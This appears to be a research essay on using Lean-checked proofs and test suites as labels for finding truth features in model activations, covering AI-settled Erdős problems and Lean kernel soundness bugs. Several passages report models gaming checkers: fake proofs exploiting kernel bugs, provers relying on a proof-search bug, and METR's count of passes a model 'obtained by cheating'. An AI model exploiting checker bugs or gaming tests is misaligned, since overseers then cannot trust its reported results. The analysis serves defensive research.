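Companies usually announce their successes without saying how many problems their models failed to solve. Adamczewski and Bloom therefore fixed a list of problems in advance. Bloom chose 68 conjectures that were open in August 2026 and that he considered especially interesting and difficult. Each AI system got one attempt per conjecture, with $300 of computing and 72 hours, and had to prove either the conjecture or its negation in Lean.

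GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's strongest model at the time, settled two of the 68. Four other models, including Claude Fable 5.1, settled none. Astra settled three more in further attempts with larger budgets and different settings.

| Problem | Subject | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sets of numbers whose subsets have different sums | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
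| 74 | Colouring networks that are nearly two-colourable | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | Primes that divide sums of pairs | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | Trees inside networks with many links | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | How many links a network can have without containing a given pattern | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Problem 1 dates from 1931 and concerns sets of numbers whose subsets all have different sums. Both {1, 2, 4, 8} and {3, 5, 6, 7} have this property, but the largest number in the second set is 7 instead of 8. Erdős conjectured that in a set of n numbers with this property, the largest is always at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. Astra proved that it can fall below any given fraction of 2ⁿ if n is large enough.

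The attempts cost more than $220,000 in total. The 14 successful ones cost about $4,600, so about 98% of the money went to unsuccessful attempts.

People and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems by 29 October, many of them through a single release by OpenAI, according to Epoch AI's project page, *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026).

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 math manuscripts written by an unreleased model and grouped into 372 families of related results. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, the average result took as much computing as three hours of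 thinking by ChatGPT Pro, but a few, including a case of the Hodge conjecture, didn't follow the standard procedure.

About 42% of the main results have a Lean proof, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs*. That is about 156 results if each family has one main result. OpenAI warned that the rest might contain errors, and within a day it withdrew three manuscripts. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems that stumped researchers* attributes the withdrawals to a sign error in one paper that also affected two others. OpenAI revised 14 more manuscripts. According to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, OpenAI says its own audit found the problems, but Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts.

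Human checking has been slow. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at 30 manuscripts in his field. He thought seven were relevant, and only one of them had a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be right or fixable but thinks some proofs contain errors, possibly serious ones. In late November, nobody had verified the Hodge proof, and one specialist doubted that anyone understood it, according to 72news.ru's *FT* (2026), which relays a Financial Times report.

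The opinion of an expert or an AI system is a poor substitute for a proof checker on these questions. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician reports that a senior colleague couldn't follow the paper on one of his favourite problems, and that ChatGPT dismissed at least one prominent result as a hallucination when she asked about the release. Only the results with Lean proofs are therefore suitable as trusted labels, and only after researchers confirm that each Lean statement says what the English one does.

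### Longer proofs and larger claims

The most famous result so far is a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found with Claude and released on 20 November 2026. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns how prime numbers are distributed. The proof was a Lean library of about 17 million lines in 175,187 files.

Within a day, dozens of people had compiled the proof and several independently written checkers had accepted it, according to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). On 25 November, a group at Anthropic posted a version of about 76,000 lines, which also passed. Efforts to understand the proof are less advanced. Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), a 265-page draft guide, still relies on 13 hypotheses it doesn't prove. In early December, the mathematician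 James Maynard said that nobody fully understood the proof, according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

Some other large claims are less settled. In September, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid motion, together with a Lean proof. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge found that the Lean proof and the written paper don't match. Hansen thinks the Lean code solves the problem. If he is right, the mismatch makes the paper harder to trust but doesn't affect the label.

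On 26 October, OpenAI claimed three more results. It released its model's proof of the Kakeya conjecture and its disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely believed limit on how fast programs can solve satisfiability puzzles. The third is a 1,147-page proof about the Yang–Mills equations of physics. OpenAI is withholding it while a committee of physicists decides what to do with it, so outsiders can't check a label based on it.

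### Constructions found by search

Some open questions ask whether an object with certain properties exists, so an example proves that the answer is yes. In May 2025, Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve, a system in which language models propose changes to programs and an automatic scorer keeps the best ones. One of its programs found a way for 593 spheres to touch a central sphere of the same size in 11 dimensions without overlapping. The previous record was 592. A computer can confirm the result by checking the distances between all 175,528 pairs of outer spheres.

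In July 2026, Alpöge presented a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in three dimensions, which he said he had found with Claude Fable 5. The conjecture is that if a rule uses polynomials to send each point to another, and passes a certain test based on its derivatives, then another polynomial rule can undo it. The counterexample passes the test but sends two different points to the same place, and checking this takes only algebra.

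Other constructions must come with a proof. OpenAI (2026) announced in May that one of its models had disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which sets an upper limit on how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. No single arrangement can refute the conjecture, because it concerns what happens as n grows, so the model had to prove that an endless series of arrangements exceeds the limit. The written proof is 18 pages, but the Lean version is 1.2 million lines, mainly because it relies on a deep theorem that nobody had yet formalized (Epoch AI, *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős*, 2026).

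A search for objects can only confirm that one exists. The 593 spheres prove that at least 593 fit but don't show whether 594 fit. Epoch AI runs a collection of open problems that require finding such objects, and estimates that 10% to 40% of them have no solution of the required kind.

### Why a solved problem isn't yet a label

A batch of constructions would give researchers only true statements of the form "such an object exists". Proof search gives a better balance of true and false statements because it can also end in a disproof. Astra's five results are three proofs and two disproofs. Researchers can complete the balance by pairing each statement with its opposite, written in similar words.

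Most mathematicians already thought the Riemann hypothesis was true, so its proof doesn't help separate a model's own view from theirs. Disproofs of popular conjectures are much more useful because, as with the birthday puzzle, people were confident and mistaken. In problem 74, Erdős and two colleagues suspected that certain networks could need infinitely many colours, but Astra proved that three are enough. A signal that tracks expert opinion would probably get this problem wrong, as it would the unit distance conjecture.

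Once a proof is published, people learn the answer and later models train on it. In those models, a signal for human belief will then match the checker's answer. The question remains usable for models whose training data ended before the proof was published. Epoch AI notes that the models it had evaluated by late October all had published cutoff dates no later than June 2026, before anyone had solved any of the 68 problems.

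The most serious difficulty is that a model may settle a question after days of work without having had any view on the answer when it first read the question. Astra disproved problem 1 twice, in 27 hours and 84 hours, and failed in two other attempts. It proved problem 548 in one of three attempts. The model might still have had a correct hunch from the start, as mathematicians often do, but we can't infer that from its finding a proof.

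Researchers could instead read the activations late in the search. With an ordinary puzzle, the model's notes might reveal the answer by then, so a signal for "what a reader would believe" would also match it. Research proofs might be different, because even experts struggle to follow them. If researchers read the activations before the notes state a conclusion or report that Lean has accepted anything, the model might already have the answer while a reader of the notes would still be unsure. This is speculative, and the test would not rule out a signal for what a reader as capable as the model would believe.

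### Record the answers, then look for the proofs

Researchers can deal with publication and hindsight by recording what each candidate truth feature says before anyone knows the answer.

1. They save a copy of the model and fix the list of candidates.
2. They collect open statements, write each one with its opposite, and translate both into Lean. People check the translations.
3. They record every candidate's answer to every statement. They then publish a digital fingerprint of the file, a short code that would change if anyone altered the answers later.
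4. They search for a proof or disproof of the statements on which the candidates disagree, with the same budget for each.
5. They score the candidates on whatever Lean settles and leave the rest unlabelled.

The system that searches for proofs doesn't have to be the model under study. OpenAI hasn't released Astra's weights, so outside researchers can't read its activations, but they could probe an open-weight model and pay to use Astra to find the proofs.

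For an open-weight model whose training data ended before August 2026, researchers already have the 17 solved Erdős problems and perhaps 156 Lean-checked results from OpenAI's release. They would only have to settle on their candidates without using these answers. But by the earlier formula, to choose reliably among eight candidates with 156 labels, they would need a model that knows roughly 58% of the answers when it reads the questions, which is a lot to expect of a single pass over research problems.

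The procedure also favours a wrong signal that tracks whether someone could find a proof of a statement for $300. This signal would match all the labels, because it would classify every statement the search proves as true and every statement the search disproves as false. It would be wrong only on true statements whose proofs can't be found for $300, and the search leaves those unlabelled. A larger budget would expose the error in some cases, just as a larger test suite exposes a signal that only tracks passing the smaller one. For example, the successful proof of problem 571 cost $617.

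### The cost of each label

Adamczewski and Bloom estimate that each settled Erdős problem costs about $10,000, based on two successes in 68 attempts at $300 each. This is slightly low because they metered Astra's use at an older model's prices, and each failed attempt actually cost between $545 and $572. At the true prices, the run cost about $37,000 and settled three problems, or about $12,000 each. Adamczewski and Bloom don't count one of the three because it went over $300.

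Dividing the $220,000 for all attempts by the five problems gives $44,000 per problem. This figure is too high for our purposes because it includes the cost of solving some problems again. The table compares both estimates with the cost of proving competition-style theorems, using the prices and success rates reported by Klingner and colleagues.

| Source of labels | Cost per label | 30 labels | 1,310 labels |
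|---|---|---|---|
| Competition-style theorems | Under $3 | Under $90 | Under $4,000 |
| Erdős set, fixed budget | About $10,000 | $300,000 | $13 million |
| Erdős set, all attempts | About $44,000 | $1.3 million | $58 million |

The last column gives the number of labels needed with eight candidates and a model that knows a fifth of the answers. The Erdős set has only 68 conjectures, so it couldn't supply that many.

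OpenAI's release gives a rougher estimate. If the model spent three hours on each of the 4,000 problems, successful or not, the total would be 12,000 hours, or about 77 hours for each of the 156 results with Lean proofs. Writing the Lean proofs takes more time. For the Navier–Stokes problem, OpenAI reported 88 hours for the solution and another 17 for formalization and checking.

In the earlier example with two candidates, searching only where they disagree reduced the number of labels from 922 to 37. At $10,000 per label, that would lower the cost from $9.2 million to $370,000.

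Researchers could save even more by avoiding famous problems. Bloom chose his 68 problems because their solutions would deserve a place in a leading journal, but a question doesn't have to be interesting to provide a label. A computer can generate statements about whole numbers that nobody has asked about, and these count as open too. Many would be easy to settle, and the model might know more of the answers at first reading.

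Mathematicians' unpublished results are another cheap source of questions. For the First Proof project, mathematicians contributed problems from their own research that they had solved but never posted online. In the project's second round, expert referees gave a passing grade to at least one AI solution for seven of the ten problems. Researchers using such results would have to pay only for a Lean version of an existing proof, not for a search.

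## When the checker is wrong

A checker can accept a wrong answer or reject a right one, and either mistake can give a question a false label. Lean has accepted proofs of false statements, and test suites have rejected correct programs. If the false labels are random, researchers can compensate by collecting more labels. False labels are a much bigger problem if one of the wrong candidates can predict them.

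### The Collatz "disproof"

The Collatz procedure halves a number if it is even, and triples it and adds one if it is odd. Repeating this from 6 gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. The Collatz conjecture, which nobody has proved or disproved, is that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1.

On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted Lean "disproof" of the conjecture. The disproof was invalid, but Lean's kernel accepted it because the kernel left part of a definition unchecked. Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, explained the bug in a postmortem that the forum user skybrian quotes at length in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. Lean normally catches this kind of mistake before a definition reaches the kernel, but a program inside a Lean file can send a definition to the kernel directly.

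On 28 July, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of "False", a statement that is false by definition. Every statement follows from False, so anyone who can prove False can prove both the Collatz conjecture and its negation. The Lean team wrote a fix within an hour of Gopinathan's report, and the release notes for version 4.32.2 list it (Lean, 2026).

Kumar's disproof had also passed nanoda, an independent kernel for Lean that Chris Bailey wrote in another programming language. Nanoda checked the part that the official kernel skipped, but it had an unrelated bug, and the disproof exploited both bugs. Nanoda's bug had been publicly reported and fixed about a week earlier, so only an outdated copy accepted the disproof. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the AI model had seen the report about nanoda.

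### More bugs, many of them found with AI

Six days before the Collatz fix, Lean released a fix for another kernel bug, which Patrick Hulin had found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. Lean's August notes for version 4.33.0 list these two among five definite soundness bugs, meaning bugs that let a checker accept a false claim. Version 4.33.0 still accepted another proof of False, which most independent kernels rejected, according to Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "rec-missing-ih"*.

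A bug can also lie outside the kernel. *A "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin* (September 2026), by the security company Trail of Bits, describes how the company made Lean display a nonsensical proof of the theorem as correct. The fault was in a function that cuts up text, and the company found it while using GPT-5.6.

Lean isn't the only proof assistant with soundness bugs. A search with Claude Opus 4.6 found seven proofs of False in Rocq, and Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* notes that people have found such bugs in Isabelle and many others. De Moura expects that "This is going to keep happening", as quoted by Brossard (2026), in *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug*.

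These bugs give little reason to doubt ordinary proofs. Kumar's disproof and Hulin's bug both require a program that misleads the kernel, and someone proving an ordinary theorem has no reason to write one. But if developers reward a model for every proof that Lean accepts, training can favour such tricks. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) describes an older bug that let one of Lean's proof-search commands report success without a properly checked proof. At least three of the proofs claimed for the model DeepSeek-Prover-V2 relied on it.

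Fake proofs make up a larger share of accepted proofs on hard questions, where genuine proofs are rare. Suppose a prover settled two problems out of 68, as GPT-6 Astra did with the Erdős set, and also got a fake proof accepted once in every 1,000 attempts. It would produce about 29 genuine proofs for each fake, so about 3% of its accepted proofs would be fake. On competition problems, where the best prover tested by Klingner and colleagues succeeded 92% of the time, the same rate of fakes would make only about 0.1% of accepted proofs fake.

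### Catching a false proof

One defence is to export the finished proof to a file and check it in a separate process, so that programs in the original Lean files can't interfere. For proofs whose authors might be dishonest, Lean's developers recommend a tool called comparator, which does this and also restricts the axioms a proof may use. Comparator protects against Hulin's bug, which can be exploited only if the misleading program runs in the same process as the kernel. It didn't protect against Kumar's bug, because the exported proof still contained the unchecked part.

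Another defence is to run several kernels. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that a bug in one version of the kernel is unlikely to be present in a version written in a different language. This is a fair assumption about accidental bugs in kernels written separately, but some kernels have a common origin. Lean4lean derives directly from the official kernel and probably shares some of its bugs, according to Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "lean4lean"*, and the Collatz bug did affect it. Kumar's disproof also showed that a single proof can exploit a different bug in each of two kernels. Running more kernels still makes such a proof harder to find, provided they are all up to date.

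The Lean Kernel Arena tests these kernels on a public suite that includes 97 invalid proofs and 150 valid ones. It ranks kernels by how few invalid proofs they accept, and breaks ties by how few valid proofs they reject. In late November 2026, the official kernel judged all 247 correctly, while the lowest-ranked of the 36 checkers accepted six invalid proofs. A perfect score shows only that a kernel doesn't have the faults the suite tests for, many of which someone had to discover first.

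People checking the proof of the Riemann hypothesis used several of these defences. TASR's *Experti potvrdili dôkaz Riemannovej hypotézy matematika L. Alpögeho* reports that they ran their checkers on the exported proof to rule out malicious code in the source files. People who compiled the library separately had obtained the same exported file. *Гипотеза Римана* (2026) reports that two comparison tools confirmed that the five main theorems matched their stated claims. On 22 November, Lean's own kernel was still re-checking the full export.

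Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle* explains that the Lean and Mathlib teams also checked whether the code stated the right hypothesis, which no kernel can do.

### A valid proof of the wrong statement

A translation mistake can produce a false label even if the proof is flawless. For example, someone might translate sentences about whole numbers into Lean using natural numbers, even though the sentences allow negative ones. Lean's natural numbers are 0, 1, 2 and so on, so Lean sets 2 − 3 to 0 rather than −1.

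| English sentence | In ordinary arithmetic | In the Lean version | Resulting label |
|---|---|---|---|
| "a − b is never negative" | False, since 2 − 3 = −1 | True, since 2 − 3 = 0 | True |
| "(a − b) + b always equals a" | True | False, since (2 − 3) + 3 = 3 | False |

Both labels are wrong, and adding more kernels wouldn't help, because every sound kernel would accept the two proofs.

Experts also make mistakes when they translate theorems into Lean. For *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics*, Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues (2026) wrote Lean versions of the main theorems of 50 papers. The work took ten months, and the team reviewed every statement by hand. They then used Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol to check the statements and found mistakes in 11 of the 50 (22%), which they corrected before release.

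In seven other papers, the published theorem itself left out an assumption and was false without it. Most of the omissions were trivial. For example, one theorem fails when a certain number is 1, because the logarithm of 1 is zero. Browning and colleagues added the missing assumptions to the Lean versions. If researchers show a model the published sentence but take the label from the corrected Lean version, a signal that correctly classifies the sentence as false, read literally, will be scored as wrong.

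Other collections have similar problems. FormalConjectures, a collection of mostly open problems, had 3,604 statements and 511 corrections by October 2026, according to Browning and colleagues. That is about one correction for every seven statements, but the error rate could be lower or higher, because a statement can need several corrections and some errors may remain. *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (2025) found 16 competition problems that nobody could prove as written, about 3% of that benchmark.

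Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran automatic checks on five Lean benchmarks and their variants, about 10,000 problems in all. The checks raised 4,833 warnings, 398 of which came with a mechanical proof that something was wrong, such as a counterexample. These counts aren't error rates, because the variants repeat many of the same problems. *Beyond Compilation* (2026) tests whether Lean translations keep the meaning of 227 textbook statements. Of the original statements, 18 were false as written or had lost some of their context.

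A faulty translation gives a false label only if the Lean version is true and the English sentence is false, or the reverse, so the share of false labels should be lower than the share of faulty translations. Some faults, however, allow almost any label. An earlier version of one benchmark problem had assumptions that contradicted each other, which let Lean prove any conclusion. Researchers can test for this by replacing the conclusion with its negation. If Lean accepts a proof of that too, either the assumptions contradict each other or one of the proofs exploits a bug.

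### Wrong acceptances and wrong rejections

With theorems, only a wrong acceptance produces a false label. If a kernel rejects a valid proof, the statement stays unlabelled, provided that researchers never count a failed proof as evidence of falsehood. With programs, a rejection is also a label, so a wrong rejection produces a false label too.

| Checker | If it wrongly accepts | If it wrongly rejects |
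|---|---|---|
| Proof kernel | The statement may get the wrong label | The statement gets no label |
| Test suite | A faulty program counts as correct | A correct program counts as faulty |

The function that added up the wrong positions in a list was wrongly accepted because it passed both of its tests. Wrong rejections are also common. In February 2026, OpenAI audited 138 of the 500 programming tasks in SWE-bench Verified, which come from real software projects. At least 59.4% of the audited tasks had flawed tests that reject correct solutions. OpenAI had chosen tasks that models often failed, so this isn't the rate for the whole benchmark. But even if all the other tasks were sound, about 82 of the 500, or 16%, would be flawed. OpenAI also judged about 30% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro, a harder set, to be broken.

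Suppose a task requires an error message when a file is missing, and the tests accept only the exact wording of the reference solution. A correct program that words the message differently fails and is labelled incorrect. That label counts against a signal that tracks whether the program does what the task requires, and in favour of one that tracks whether it resembles the reference solution.

Wrong acceptances can distort a measurement just as badly. In June 2026, METR, an organization that tests AI systems, estimated GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. The estimates ranged from 11.3 hours to more than 270, depending on how METR scored passes that the model obtained by cheating. METR doesn't consider these figures robust.

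### False labels that fall at random

Discarding a candidate after one wrong answer works badly if even a few labels are false. With sixteen candidates, two readings for each of eight probes, this rule needed 33 checked answers when every label was right. If 1% of the labels are false, a perfect truth feature matches all 33 with probability 0.99³³, or about 72%, so researchers would discard it about 28% of the time.

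Keeping the candidate with the most matches is much safer. Let f be the share of false labels, and suppose that they fall at random. A candidate with accuracy a matches a label if both are right or both are wrong, so its expected score is

a(1 − f) + (1 − a)f = f + a(1 − 2f)

The order of the candidates stays the same as long as f is below one half, but every gap between them shrinks to 1 − 2f times its original size, so the number of labels needed grows by a factor of 1/(1 − 2f)². The last column of the table applies this to the earlier example, in which eight candidates and a gap of 0.1 required 1,310 labels.

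| False labels | Chance that strict elimination discards a perfect candidate (33 questions) | Labels needed when keeping the best scorer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 1,310 |
| 0.1% | 3% | 1,320 |
| 1% | 28% | 1,360 |
| 5% | 82% | 1,620 |
| 10% | 97% | 2,050 |

Researchers could also keep the elimination rule but discard a candidate only at its fourth disagreement with the checker. With sixteen candidates, 61 questions and 1% false labels, this discards a perfect candidate about 0.3% of the time. The chance that at least one rival survives is about 1% if each is wrong on between 20% and 80% of the questions.

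### A candidate that predicts the checker's mistakes

More labels don't help if a wrong candidate can predict which labels will be false. Suppose a model has a signal for "the checker accepts this" that is always right. If 1% of the labels are false, this signal scores 100%, while a perfect truth feature scores about 99% and can never beat it. The two tie 72% of the time after 33 labels and 5% of the time after 300. After 1,310 labels, the truth feature almost certainly has the lower score.

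A signal can score higher than one that always follows the truth, even if it predicts only some of the checker's mistakes. If 1% of the labels are false, the signal that always follows the truth scores 99%. A signal that follows the truth except on a tenth of the false labels, where it matches the label, scores 99.1%. With enough labels to detect the difference, researchers would select the second signal.

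When every label was right, the checker-running simulator could do no better than the model's own view. With false labels it can do better, but only if the model can predict where the checker will go wrong. The model is unlikely to predict kernel bugs, since the wording of a theorem gives little hint that someone will find a fake proof of it. Translation mistakes are easier to predict, because people often make the same ones, such as forgetting about zero. Flawed tests may be the easiest, because OpenAI's audit found that leading models had seen some of the SWE-bench Verified problems in training, so a model might recall what the tests require.

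Choosing the wrong signal lowers accuracy by only 1% on the checkable questions, but it could lower accuracy far more on other questions. "The checker accepts this" has no clear meaning for a claim such as "the plan will leave the wells safe", so the signal's output for that claim could have little to do with what the model believes.

### Choosing among the remedies

| Remedy | Errors at random | Errors that a rival predicts | Main cost |
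|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the best scorer | Works | Favours the rival | About 4% more labels if 1% are false |
| Use several checkers | Leaves fewer errors | Leaves fewer errors, unless the checkers share them | A second kernel, translation or test suite |
| Audit the disputed items | Works | Works if the auditors are right | People's time |

When a rival signal predicts the checker's errors, allowing a few disagreements works a little better than keeping only the best scorer. After 61 questions, this approach would usually leave both the truth feature and the "checker accepts" signal on the list. Researchers would then know they hadn't yet singled out the truth feature, instead of confidently choosing the wrong signal.

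A second checker helps only if it independently redoes the step that went wrong. A second kernel can catch kernel bugs but not translation mistakes. To catch translation mistakes, two people could translate each sentence separately and try to prove in Lean that their versions are equivalent. If each person gets 22% of the sentences wrong and their mistakes are unrelated, both will be wrong on about 5% of sentences, and wrong in the same way on fewer. The true figure is probably higher, because both translators may overlook the same special case. For programs, researchers could use two test suites by different authors and drop any program on which the suites disagree.

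Audits take little work if researchers inspect only the items on which the candidates disagree, since false labels on the other items can't affect the choice. If 1% of 1,000 labels are false, a perfect truth feature and a perfect "checker accepts" signal differ on about ten items. An auditor would find that all of those labels were wrong, and correcting them would put the truth feature ahead. Real candidates make mistakes of their own and would disagree more often. If they differed on 20% of the questions, there would be about 200 items to audit, though a random sample of these might be enough.

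Researchers should save the proofs as well as the labels. When someone fixes a kernel bug, they can recheck every saved proof with the new version and withdraw any label that depended on the bug.

Auditing translations and test suites, though, requires the human judgement that checkable questions were supposed to avoid. Comparing an English sentence with a line of Lean is much easier than deciding whether a hard theorem is true, but the 11 faulty statements from the *Annals* had already passed a human review. Browning and colleagues found them only with the help of AI models, and an auditor who relies on such help has to trust another model's judgement or check each of its findings by hand.
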